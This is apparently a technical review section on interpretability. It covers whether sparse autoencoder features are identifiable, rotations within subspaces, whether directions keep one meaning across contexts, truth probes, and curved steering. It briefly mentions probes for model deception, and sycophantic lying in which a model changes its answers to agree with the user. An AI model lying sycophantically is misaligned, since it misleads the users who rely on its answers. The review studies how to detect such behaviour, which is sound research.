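A point with coordinates (3, 4) in a two-dimensional block has coordinates (5, 0) if we rotate the axes so that the first one passes through it. The point then looks like a pure case of one concept instead of a mixture of two, but its reconstruction and norm are unchanged. Fel and colleagues therefore treat the subspace, rather than any basis of it, as the unit. If the directions need not be perpendicular, reconstruction alone constrains them even less, because any invertible change of basis preserves it.

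The loadings of the regions Shafran and colleagues fit have the same problem, and no amount of data can favour one rotation over another. Statisticians have long handled this by convention. *A binary factor model* (2026), for example, suggests the standard procedures varimax and promax when the loadings are hard to interpret. These choose a rotation with a few large loadings and many small ones, which makes the axes easier to read but adds no evidence that they are the right ones.

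A probe that uses all the coordinates can compensate for a rotation by rotating its weights, but a probe that uses only one or two coordinates may get much worse. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a linear autoencoder and reports a pattern consistent with it. The team repeatedly trained Pythia-160M on its own output and fine-tuned an SAE after each round. Compared with a control model trained on real text, reconstruction and probes on the full code largely recovered, but probes on the best few atoms did not.

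### Three planes

Suppose a feature occupies a plane, and its two coordinates are independent and Gaussian with equal variance. The cloud of points looks the same after any rotation, so it has no preferred axes. With unequal variances the cloud is an ellipse, but its longest axis need not be a feature. For example, if two atoms 60 degrees apart have independent Gaussian strengths of equal variance, the longest axis lies halfway between them. Infinitely many other pairs of atoms would produce the same ellipse.

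Now suppose the two coordinates are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, so the points fill a square. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes the coordinates dependent, because when the first reaches its maximum of √2, at a corner of the square, the second must be zero. Only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees keep them independent, and those only reorder the axes or flip their signs.

This is a case of the classical result behind independent component analysis (ICA), a method for recovering hidden sources from mixtures of them. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) states that independent sources are recoverable up to order and scale if at most one of them is Gaussian. The key step is a 1953 theorem that if two weighted sums of the same independent variables, with no zero weights, are independent, then the variables must be Gaussian. In superposition there are more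 sources than dimensions, and *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) treats identifiability in that case as a property of the directions themselves.

Finally, suppose the points are spread evenly around a circle, with coordinates cos θ and sin θ. The coordinates are not Gaussian, but they are dependent, because when one is 1 the other must be 0. The data fix the plane and the distances between points but not the starting angle, so placing Monday at zero degrees is a convention. If the activations instead gather in seven clusters, as Gupta and colleagues found for weekdays, the clusters mark seven directions, but no pair of axes represents them.

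The Gaussian is the only rotationally symmetric distribution with independent coordinates. ICA can't find axes in any rotationally symmetric block, because the coordinates are either Gaussian or dependent on one another. Fel and colleagues derive block sparsity from a prior that spreads the coordinates uniformly over a ball, so under their model the axes of a block can't be recovered.

### How intersecting strata single out an atom

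Other strata can fix directions that one stratum leaves undetermined. Suppose atoms 1 and 2 are active on some tokens and atoms 1 and 3 on others, with Gaussian strengths of either sign, so that neither plane has preferred axes. The two planes intersect in a line, which is the direction of atom 1. If atoms 2 and 3 are active together on a third group of tokens, the intersections of their plane with the first two give the directions of atoms 2 and 3. If atoms 1 and 2 always occurred together, however, the data would not determine their individual directions.

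An intersection doesn't always identify an atom. In three dimensions, any two distinct planes through the origin share a line, so the plane spanned by atoms 1 and 2 meets the plane spanned by atoms 3 and 4 in a line that generally contains no atom. This can't happen if the four atoms are linearly independent, because then no point can have two different codes. More generally, if the atoms in two supports are all linearly independent, the subspaces they span intersect exactly in the span of the shared atoms.

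Signal processing had theorems of this type before researchers used SAEs to interpret language models. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves uniqueness when every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent, where k is the maximum number of atoms active in a sample. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) adds a condition on the supports, the sets of atoms that are active together. For each atom, some group of supports must have only that atom in common. With four atoms used two at a time, the supports {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4}, and {4,1} meet this condition, and the theorem requires 28 suitably chosen samples. With 4,096 atoms and 40 active, it requires more than 2³²⁰ samples, so this guarantee is of no direct use for SAEs.

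### The identifiability theorem for sparse autoencoders

Nelson and colleagues define identifiability by comparing two SAEs trained separately on the same distribution. The model is nearly identifiable if both the dictionaries and the codes differ only slightly after reordering atoms and flipping signs. Rescaling doesn't need to be accounted for because every atom has length one. Both SAEs could learn the same wrong dictionary, so a match doesn't show that the dictionary is correct, but if they differ substantially, at least one is wrong.

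Their theorem has four main conditions:

- For any two inputs, the atoms in their combined supports are well separated, in the sense of the restricted isometry property.
- For each atom, some pair of observed supports shares that atom and no other. For any two atoms, there are also two supports with nothing in common that contain one atom each.
- Codes with the same support vary in all k directions.
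- Both SAEs reconstruct every input to within a small error ε.

The proof follows the example of the two planes. If k inputs have the same support in the first SAE and vary enough to span its subspace, the second SAE must have a support with nearly the same subspace, because it reconstructs those inputs almost exactly. Now suppose two supports in the first SAE share only atom i. Their counterparts in the second SAE must share exactly one atom, which is the match for atom i. If they shared none, they would be too far apart for both to pass close to atom i. If they shared two, the original pair would have to nearly share a second direction. The difference between matched atoms is at most proportional to ε, and the difference between codes also goes to zero as ε does.

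The required ε is very small. For k = 40, the proof requires an error of at most about 1% of an activation's length on every input, even if the atoms are perfectly separated. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M have typical errors of about 40%. The theorem identifies properties that should help SAEs agree, but it doesn't guarantee that these SAEs do.

Curved features can also violate the condition that codes vary in all k directions. While formalizing the proof in Lean, a language whose proofs are checked by computer, Nelson and colleagues found that their original version of this condition was too weak. They now require the codes for each support to fill a region with positive volume. They regard exceptions as pathological, because k atoms would then be describing fewer than k degrees of freedom. But dilution is one such exception, since the strengths of 16 atoms active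 on a circle trace a curve, which has no volume. Noise would add some volume, but the bound weakens as the region gets thinner.

### A more stable SAE

Even a perfectly stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. Nelson and colleagues' counterexample has two perpendicular atoms and two tilted atoms in the same plane, and an encoder can represent every point in that plane with either pair. An ordinary SAE can therefore have the same ambiguity as a block.

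The identifiable SAE (iSAE) changes the TopK SAE in two ways. It uses AbsTopK, which keeps the k values that are largest in absolute size, so one atom can represent both a direction and its opposite. It also adds a penalty that keeps competing atoms apart. For each input, the penalty takes the 2k atoms with the largest values and sums each one's squared cosines with the others. A further version, iSAE-ME, replaces the one-pass encoder with one that revises its choice of atoms over five steps.

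To measure agreement, they trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms and k = 40 from different random seeds, matched the atoms between runs, and compared which atoms were active on the same inputs. The table shows the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| Data | TopK | AbsTopK | iSAE | iSAE-ME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, random atoms | 0.113 | 0.487 | 0.487 | 0.997 |
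| Artificial, clustered atoms | 0.149 | 0.393 | 0.497 | 0.873 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.398 | 0.631 | 0.526 | 0.375 |
| DINOv2 (images) | 0.519 | 0.524 | 0.585 | 0.356 |

On Pythia, the overlap of 0.398 means that two TopK runs share roughly 23 of their 40 active atoms. AbsTopK raises this to about 31 by allowing negative strengths. Adding the penalty lowers agreement on Pythia but raises it on DINOv2 and on the clustered artificial data. The average cosine between matched atoms rises less, from 0.813 with TopK to 0.873 with AbsTopK. Both AbsTopK and iSAE reconstruct real activations slightly worse than TopK.

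The five-step encoder is nearly perfect on the simpler artificial data. On real activations, it has the lowest reconstruction error but also the least agreement. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to optimization. Another possibility is that real activations have no unique sparse dictionary, so a more flexible encoder finds more solutions that are equally good.

### Atoms that are combinations of other atoms

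So far both dictionaries have had the same size. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) allows the number of features to be unknown, which adds another ambiguity because one atom may equal a positive combination of others. For example, two atoms 20 degrees to either side of a feature can reproduce it exactly if both are active at equal strength, so a larger dictionary could use this pair in place of the single atom.

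A list of features is called ε-identifiable if the atoms of every alternative list that explains the same data can be sorted into separate groups, one for each feature. Some nonnegative weighted sum of the atoms in each group must have a cosine similarity of at least 1 − ε with that group's feature. An alternative may therefore split a feature into several atoms, but it can't be shorter than the original list. If it has the same length, each group contains one atom, and the two lists match up to order and scale, within the same cosine tolerance.

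Chen and colleagues prove that such a list exists, with ε shrinking to zero as the problem grows, when each activation contains only a few features, their strengths are not negligible, their directions are nearly perpendicular, and they rarely occur together. With n features, any two must co-occur on far less than 1/√n of the tokens where either one appears. For 16,384 features, 1/√n is about 0.8%. If 64 of them were active at random on each token, any two would co-occur on about 0.4% of each other's tokens, so even mildly correlated features would fail this condition. In an experiment with 256 artificial features, the share an SAE recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√n.

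The theorem doesn't show how to undo a split, because it compares only lists that meet all its conditions. Two parts that always occur together violate the co-occurrence condition, and two near-copies that are active on different tokens violate the condition that directions be nearly perpendicular. The theorem also doesn't determine the axes of a multidimensional feature, because the feature's coordinates are normally active together. Nelson and colleagues use a condition on supports that is easier to meet, since in principle a few tokens that separate two atoms are enough.

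### Why two training runs disagree

Different training runs often learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 atoms on a layer of Llama 3 8B and found that SAEs with different seeds shared only 30% of their atoms. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. Chen and colleagues also found TopK less consistent than L1 on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

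Rotation may partly explain why SAE runs disagree. If a TopK SAE uses both atoms of a plane whenever the feature is present, its loss is the same for every rotation of the atoms that keeps both strengths positive. An L1 penalty depends on the axes, so it can be lower for some rotations than for others. That would make runs agree, but the agreement could come from the penalty rather than the network.

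Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested whether training runs learn different bases for the same region. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, changing only the initialization. They counted an atom as reappearing in another run if that run had an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of atoms reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. More training didn't eliminate the second group, which levelled off at around 8% of atoms after ten billion tokens.

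The unstable atoms of one run together spanned much the same subspace as those of another. Gerasimov and colleagues show how this can happen with an artificial example that has 80 features in general position in a 32-dimensional space and 20 more in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run and the 20 only about a quarter of the time, but the plane was more consistent across runs than its atoms. In GPT-2, however, the shared subspace has an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, far too large to be one feature. The result is consistent with rotation within small subspaces but doesn't establish it, and Gerasimov and colleagues note that other mechanisms may be involved.

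Their matching rule could also miss rotations, because a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of slightly more than 45 degrees. If an SAE covers a plane with two perpendicular axes and their opposites, every direction in the plane is within 45 degrees of one of the four atoms. Those atoms would count as perfectly stable even if each run chose a random rotation.

Curvature can also make runs disagree, because atoms that tile a curve can start anywhere along it. Rare features vary between runs too. In GPT-2, the unstable atoms were active less often than the stable ones, and removing them barely affected reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many. This kind of disagreement matters more for interpreting a particular atom than for reconstruction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction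 loss.

### Naming an axis, or reporting something else

Naming a single axis inside a block is justified if something distinguishes that axis from its rotations. The best evidence would be tokens on which the feature varies along that axis alone, or another stratum that shares only that direction with the block. Without such evidence, one can run ICA on the block's coordinates and check that the recovered components are close to independent and not Gaussian. ICA should then recover the same axes on fresh data and after another training run. An outside variable, such as the year a text mentions, can also fix a direction, but in that case the label, not the activations, determines the axis.

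A convincing description of an atom is not enough to show that the data fix its direction. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2, automatic explanations of the atoms could still score highly, but the share of stable atoms fell sharply.

When no axis stands out, the subspace is still worth reporting. The matrix D_gᵀD_g, which projects activations onto a block's subspace, is the same for every rotation of the basis, so researchers can compare it between runs. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, also count a subspace as identified even if its basis isn't. They corrupted the task examples in Llama-3-8B's prompt, then restored part of the model's activations. Restoring a subspace of about 70 of the 4,096 dimensions recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while restoring everything outside it recovered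 none.

Rotation also preserves the block's norm and the distances between its points, so a researcher can report a feature's strength and shape without choosing axes.

Principal axes, which Fel and colleagues use to interpret their blocks, are a reasonable default. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) points out that principal component analysis fixes each axis up to its sign, whereas factor analysis does not. But principal component analysis does so only if the variances along the axes differ. On an evenly sampled circle the axes are arbitrary because the variances are equal. If the variances differ by 10%, an axis estimated from 1,000 Gaussian points will typically be off by about 19 degrees. The axes also change with the mix of texts, and they need not line up with any feature, as in the example of two atoms 60 degrees apart. They are best described as the main directions of variation in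 a particular dataset, not as concepts.

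## Does a direction mean the same thing everywhere in activation space?

A direction can mean the same thing in many contexts without meaning it in all of them. Arguments about this often mix up three claims:

- Global directions: a concept has one direction, which stands for it in every context.
- Shared directions with shifting meaning: the same directions recur across regions, but what a direction indicates, or what it does to the output, depends on the region.
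- Local directions: each region has directions of its own, as in the mixtures that Shafran and colleagues fit.

The "meaning" of a direction can be the information a researcher can read from it or its effect on the network's later layers. Researchers test the first with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, and the second by steering. The two tests often give different results.

### An SAE is linear one region at a time

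An SAE looks like a bet on global directions because it has one dictionary for the whole space. But its map from activation to reconstruction is not linear. Suppose the atoms active on an input z form the set S. Write wᵢ for row i of W_enc, bᵢ for entry i of b_enc, and dᵢ for atom i. In ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, an active atom's strength is wᵢ·z + bᵢ, so

ẑ = b_dec + Σ (wᵢ·z + bᵢ)dᵢ = A_S z + c_S

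where A_S = Σ dᵢwᵢᵀ, c_S = b_dec + Σ bᵢdᵢ, and all the sums run over the atoms in S.

Each support S has its own constants A_S and c_S. While the support stays the same, ẑ is therefore an affine function of z, meaning a linear map plus a fixed shift. Hindupur and colleagues prove that the regions with constant support cover all of activation space without overlapping.

For example, suppose a ReLU SAE has two perpendicular unit-length atoms, uses the same two vectors in its encoder, and has biases of −0.1. It reconstructs the point (1, 0.5) as (0.9, 0.4), using both atoms, and the point (1, 0.05) as (0.9, 0), using only the first. A small change in the second coordinate changes the output by the same amount near the first point but has no effect near the second.

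An MFA also computes an affine function wherever one region has all the responsibility, but its regions need not have anything in common. When an SAE's support gains one atom, A_S gains the single term dᵢwᵢᵀ and keeps all its other terms. An SAE is therefore a huge collection of local linear models built from a shared set of atoms.

This sharing means that an SAE atom adds the same direction to the reconstruction wherever it is active, but it doesn't guarantee that the direction has the same effect on later layers each time.

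### One direction, many effects

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this on three kinds of SAE for Gemma 2 2B. They removed one atom at a time from the reconstruction, in every context where it was active, and recorded the change in the model's logits, its scores for each possible next token. Removing an atom always subtracts a multiple of the same vector at that layer, but the resulting logit changes rarely pointed in one direction across contexts.

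The pattern depended on what the atoms did. The effects of atoms that helped the model recall facts, such as which country a city is in, more often stayed within a few dimensions, though usually more than one. Other atoms were active throughout tasks that depend on the prompt, such as finding an earlier occurrence of a random word pattern and copying the word that followed it. Their effects were mostly scattered, as one would expect if the right word differs from prompt to prompt.

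The scattered atoms still mattered in a task where the model had to output the label that the prompt had assigned to certain trigger words. Removing nine TopK atoms together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine randomly chosen atoms with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. An atom can therefore have a stable function, such as copying, even if its effect on the output varies.

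Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why effects vary so much. Suppose someone adds a small vector v to an activation. To a first approximation, the total probability of the tokens that express a concept changes by

σ_p(Jv) × σ_p(r) × Corr_p(r, Jv)

Here J is the matrix that converts small changes in the activation into changes in the logits, and r is a list with a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. The standard deviations and the correlation run over the vocabulary, weighted by the model's current probabilities p. All three factors depend on the context. The first, capacity, measures how much moving along v changes the output. The second, responsiveness, is small when the concept is very unlikely or almost certain. The third, alignment, measures whether the change favours the concept's tokens.

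One prompt describes a blue box and a green box, then asks for the colour of one of them. The alignment of a direction for "green" was 0.88 at the word "green" but only 0.14 at the end of the prompt. Across 50 concepts and four models, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Where alignment was low, adding a concept's direction could make the concept less likely.

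Shafran and Geva also calculated which direction would best promote each concept in each of eight neutral contexts. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept were nearly perpendicular across contexts. In later layers, their cosine similarity was still below 0.2 for most models. When a direction from one context was used in another, it had at most 40% of the alignment of the second context's own best direction.

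These are the strongest numbers in favour of local directions, but the best direction depends on which words are competing at that position, so it can change even if one fixed direction works reasonably well everywhere. Shafran and Geva's own steering results suggest that such fixed directions exist. For each concept, they found the subspace to which the output was most sensitive on average and trained a probe restricted to that subspace. The probe's direction, which is the same in every context, steered 17% to 118% better than an ordinary probe's, depending on the model.

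### Truth directions that transfer, fail and reverse

Truth is probably the most tested concept. Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score near zero means that the probe separates the two groups but rates the false statements higher.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B for five kinds of truth, including facts, logic, ethics and statements about fictional worlds. Each probe transferred well to the other kinds, but the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them. Poor transfer therefore doesn't rule out a shared direction, because training on one domain may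 fail to find it.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar result. Probes trained on the question set TruthfulQA scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. On a fourth, HaluEval, they scored below chance, although a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The cosine between the two probes' directions was only 0.08. Training probes on several datasets raised transfer by 23 to 42 points in three of the models.

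The layer matters too. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts classified them almost perfectly from layer 4 onward, but from layer 4 to layer 10 they labeled true negated versions of those facts false and false ones true. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. An early direction that tracks whether the words in a sentence go together, regardless of "not", would produce this pattern.

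A probe can also transfer for a trivial reason. The deception probe in *Rift* (2026) scored a perfect 1.0 on topics it had not seen, but all the topics used the same template, so the probe may have detected the template rather than deception. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) guards against this problem by comparing probes with a classifier that uses only the wording. Trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, the wording classifier got 0% right. Published truth probes got 7% right on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 55% on the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger model's probe clearly uses more than wording, although 55% is close to guessing.

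A truth direction can even reverse within one conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. Some training prompts declared an "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers, so that the direction would not simply track the model's behaviour. The researchers then replayed scripted conversations, including one in which the model ends up describing itself as a god. Answers to basic science questions stayed on the correct sides, but answers to questions about the conversation's topic switched, so that the false ones looked factual.

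In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the answers swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect, and the smaller 4B model barely changed. The 27B model's own answers also changed, and its accuracy on questions about the role play with the god fell from 77.8% to 0%.

The direction may have kept a single meaning throughout, one closer to "what this speaker would hold to be true" than to "true". In that case the label was wrong and the direction was global. Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation, which a wrong label does not explain as easily. But they steered at different token positions from the ones they probed, so the two results may concern different representations.

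Ying and colleagues also found a mismatch between reading and steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, they isolated directions specific to one domain and a general direction shared by all of them. Steering with most of the specific directions slightly widened the gap between the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers, by 0.05 on average, while steering with the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. The test questions were all factual, which favours directions fitted to factual data. Still, a direction that is good for detecting falsehoods in many domains may be poor for steering.

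### Shared directions with local strengths

In *Invariant Atoms*, Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) propose that directions are shared and only their strengths vary with context. They collected 1,400 sentences, each with about 24 rewordings that kept its meaning and 21 edits that changed it. For each of seven language models, they computed the difference between the original sentence's activation and each variant's. They trained 256 directions, called atoms, to reconstruct the differences produced by the meaning-changing edits while responding as little as possible to rewordings. In a second version, a small network multiplies each atom by a factor between 0 and 2 that depends on the sentence, so it can strengthen or weaken an atom but not rotate it.

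Selectivity here is the atoms' response to a change in meaning divided by their average response to rewordings of the same sentence. The shared atoms scored between 1.05 and 2.05, and rescaling them for each sentence raised the score in every model, to between 1.26 and 2.19. Atoms trained only to reconstruct, as in an SAE, scored between 0.58 and 1.02. The atoms also affect the models' predictions. Removing the active atoms from an edited sentence's activation closed a median of 7% to 29% of the gap between the predictions for the edited sentence and those for the original. Removing inactive atoms of matching size did almost nothing.

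These results support reuse, but they don't rule out local directions. The model can rescale atoms but not rotate them, so the gain from rescaling doesn't show whether rotation would have helped more. The atoms are also only partly reproducible. Across training runs that shared a starting point, matched atoms had an average cosine of 0.66 to 0.77. On the other hand, the shared version was better for comparing sentences, matching a reworded sentence to its original 29% to 46% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 23% to 37% for the rescaled version.

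Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, study a similar question about training, comparing versions of one model instead of regions of its activation space. For repetition and for sycophancy, they selected a few dozen neurons that predict the behaviour and fitted a low-dimensional subspace to their activity. If the columns of U_a and U_b are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two such r-dimensional subspaces, their overlap is

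‖U_aᵀU_b‖² / r

This is the average squared cosine of the angles between them, and it equals one when they coincide.

After supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B, which trains the model to imitate examples, the average overlap with the original subspace was 0.745. After direct preference optimization, which trains the model to favour one of two responses, it was 0.939. A behaviour can therefore change while the directions behind it stay almost the same. The baseline for these overlaps is chance, which is r/D for random r-dimensional subspaces of a D-dimensional space. The repetition subspaces lie among only 26 neurons, so two random nine-dimensional ones would overlap by about 0.35.

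Some SAE atoms also work well as global directions. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing a probe's truth direction changed a model's answers on 18.1% of statements. Removing 16 of the 16,384 atoms in an SAE changed 12.1%, and removing random atoms changed 0.7%. Those 16 atoms both resembled the truth direction and influenced the output. Removing the 16 atoms most similar to the direction changed only 6.8%. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), removing an atom that responds to a single token lowered that token's logit, across six language models and three families of SAE. However, how much the model depends on such an atom can differ between SAE families, even for the same token.

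Steering results for broader concepts are mixed. With the SAEs in *ScopeSAE* (2026), strengthening atoms linked to helpful answers gave a win rate of 62.5%, and suppressing them gave 35.0%. The other methods compared had no consistent effect. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), changing single atoms during multiple-choice questions moved the margin between answers by 0.187 on average, compared with about 0.146 for random active atoms, and the changes went in both directions.

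### Binding makes a shared direction look local

A concept could keep one vector of its own and still appear in a different direction in each context, if the network combines the concept with its role. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, develop this idea using tensor product representations, a formalism for storing structured information in vectors. Each piece of content, called a filler, has a vector f, and each position it can occupy, called a role, has a vector r. The tensor product f ⊗ r is the table of all products of a number in f with a number in r. A sentence is the sum

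h = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Multiplying h by a vector u_j recovers the filler in role j if r_j·u_j = 1 and r_i·u_j = 0 for every other role i.

The inner product of f ⊗ r and f ⊗ r′ is (f·f)(r·r′), so if the subject and object roles are perpendicular, "actor" as a subject and "actor" as an object have perpendicular directions, although both contain the same f. An SAE would need a separate atom for each and would not show that they are related. The code is still linear in the filler for any given role, and a sentence's representation is the sum of its filler-role products.

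Zhang and McCoy tested this on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. They fitted filler vectors, role vectors and a linear map into activation space for each of six models. The fit explained over 90% of the variance in three sentence-embedding models and over 60% in three language models. Probes and SAEs built from the fitted vectors performed about as well as trained ones. Such an SAE has 159 atoms, one for each combination of word and role, all built from 82 fillers and 3 roles.

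A good fit alone doesn't show that the roles share fillers. In one of Zhang and McCoy's experiments, each filler had 128 dimensions and there were only 82 words, so the filler vectors could all be linearly independent. The linear map could then send each combination of word and role to any vector. Better evidence comes from an exploratory experiment in which the fit carried over to combinations they had left out of training. But they specified the roles themselves, which is much harder to do for ordinary text.

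Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured how much of a word's representation depends on such combinations. They took words that occur both as nouns and as verbs, such as "walk", and averaged each word's activations separately over its noun uses and its verb uses. They then split each average into four parts:

M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

Here μ is the overall mean, α(i) is the part shared by all uses of word i, β(c) is the part shared by all words in class c, and γ(i, c) is the part specific to word i in class c.

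There is a global direction for "verb", but it misses much of what changes when a particular word is used as a verb. In the deepest layers of six models, the effect of the word itself made up 66% to 85% of the squared length, the effect of its class (noun or verb) 4% to 8%, and the effect specific to the combination of word and class 10% to 25%. Because the combination effect was larger than the class effect, more than half of the average shift between a word's noun and verb uses is specific to that word. For subjects and objects, the two effects were about equally large. In the two largest models, a probe could still tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 90% to 94% accuracy after the class direction shared by all words was removed.

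Tensor products would produce all four parts. If f̄ and r̄ are the average filler and role, then

f ⊗ r = f̄ ⊗ r̄ + (f − f̄) ⊗ r̄ + f̄ ⊗ (r − r̄) + (f − f̄) ⊗ (r − r̄)

The last term is a combination effect that comes entirely from shared fillers and roles. Another possibility is that the network stores something separate for "walk" as a verb. Held-out words could distinguish the two. If the network uses binding, a linear map from α to γ fitted on some words should predict γ for others. Nonlinearity also contributes a little to combination effects. When Houghton and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on an artificial language with no combination effects, 45% of runs still showed a detectable one, usually tiny, against the 5% expected by chance.

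### A test for a single concept

Measuring alignment and effect in the same regions would separate the claims for any given concept.

1. Choose the regions without using the concept, for example from text domains or from a mixture model fitted to other data. Each region needs enough examples with and without the concept.
2. Fit a direction in each region by the same method, twice, on separate halves of the data.
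3. Compare the cosine between regions with the cosine between the two halves of one region. If estimation noise is as large as the true direction, two estimates of the same direction have a cosine of only about 0.5, so a cosine of 0.5 between regions would be consistent with a single direction.
4. Add the same vector, at the same length, in every region and measure the change in the concept's probability. Shafran and Geva's factors suggest two controls: random vectors of the same length, and contexts where the concept starts out about equally likely.

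| Directions from different regions | Effect of the same intervention | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agree up to noise | Similar | One global direction |
| Agree up to noise | Differs | Shared direction with shifting meaning |
| Disagree | Works only in the region it came from | Local directions or binding |
| Disagree | Similar | Several directions work equally well |

Ordinary cosine can be misleading in step 3 because activations barely vary in most directions. Ying and colleagues weight the cosine between two probe directions by the covariance of the test data, which makes it the correlation between the two probes' scores. The weighted cosine predicted transfer with R² = 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. This result is partly guaranteed, since a probe whose scores match those of a good probe must also be good, but the weighted cosine is still the better measure of whether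 two directions read the same thing. For steering, *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) offers a quick preliminary check, which averages the cosines between all pairs of 500 activation differences for each concept. Steering tends to work in layers where this average is high.

To distinguish local directions from binding, researchers would also need to test whether a single linear map turns one region's directions into another's for every concept, as binding predicts. They could fit the map on some concepts and test it on the rest, though they would probably need hundreds of concepts to fit it reliably.

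## Do steering and probing work better along curved paths?

Steering along curved paths helps most when the goal is an intermediate value of an ordered concept, such as a prediction of 500 on the way from 300 to 700. For broad behaviours such as rudeness or power-seeking, the results are mixed. Some failures of straight steering also come from how sharply the model responds to a change, which has little to do with the shape of its activations. Probing needs curved methods less often, because a linear probe with a few directions can usually detect a curved feature.

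### Straight steering on a circle

Researchers usually steer by adding a difference of means. If s is the average activation of texts that show a behaviour minus that of texts that don't, they replace each activation x with

x′ = x + αs

where α sets the strength. A linear probe reads activations instead of changing them. It computes a weighted sum w·x + b and classifies the activation by whether the result is positive.

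Suppose the values of a concept lie on a circle of radius one around the origin, and someone steers in a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which are 90 degrees apart. The midpoint of that path is (0.5, 0.5), only 0.71 from the centre. For points θ degrees apart, the midpoint is cos(θ/2) from the centre. If the seven weekdays were evenly spaced around the circle, the midpoint between Tuesday and Friday would be 0.22 from the centre. The midpoint between opposite points is the centre itself, which is equally far from every value.

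The straight path returns to the circle at α = 1, so it causes problems only at intermediate strengths and beyond the target. *Why Steering Works* (2026) similarly models a language model's loss of abilities as a decay that grows with distance from the points where the steering line crosses the data.

A steering vector that works from one starting point can also be wrong from another. The 90-degree turn from (1, 0) requires the vector (−1, 1), but the same turn from (−1, 0) requires the opposite vector, (1, −1). *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which steers text-to-image models, makes the vector depend on position. Its method learns a curve γ and an encoder that estimates an activation's position z along the curve. To move the activation by α, it adds γ(z + α) − γ(z). If the curve is a straight line, this difference is the same everywhere and the method reduces to ordinary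 steering.

A simpler correction is to rescale the steered activation to its original length. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes spherical steering methods that do this. In the example, stretching (0.5, 0.5) to length one gives the right point. But the correction fails when steering between opposite points on the circle, and it does little if the circle accounts for only a small part of the activation's length.

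### Steering a prediction from 300 to 700

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) tested straight steering on a task where the shape of the model's prediction can be measured. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities form a complete predicted distribution. After about 100 numbers, the prediction closely matched the distribution the numbers came from.

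Activations for distributions with means from 300 to 700, all with a standard deviation of 100, lay along a curve. The researchers subtracted the average last-layer activations for 300 from those for 700 and added half the difference to activations for 300. This should have moved the mean of the prediction to 500 without changing its spread, but the prediction became much wider. They also fitted a spline, a smooth curve through the average activations for the intermediate means. Steering along the spline moved the mean to 500 and kept the standard deviation close to 100.

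Straight steering probably widens the distribution because the model's logits level off for numbers far from the mean. At the last layer, the logits are a linear function of the activation, apart from a normalization step, so the logits at the midpoint of a straight path are roughly the average of those at its two ends. If the logits followed parabolas, as the logarithm of a normal distribution does, averaging two equally wide ones centred on 300 and 700 would give an equally wide one centred on 500, and straight steering would work almost perfectly. When the logits level off, averaging them can make 300, 500 and 700 about equally likely.

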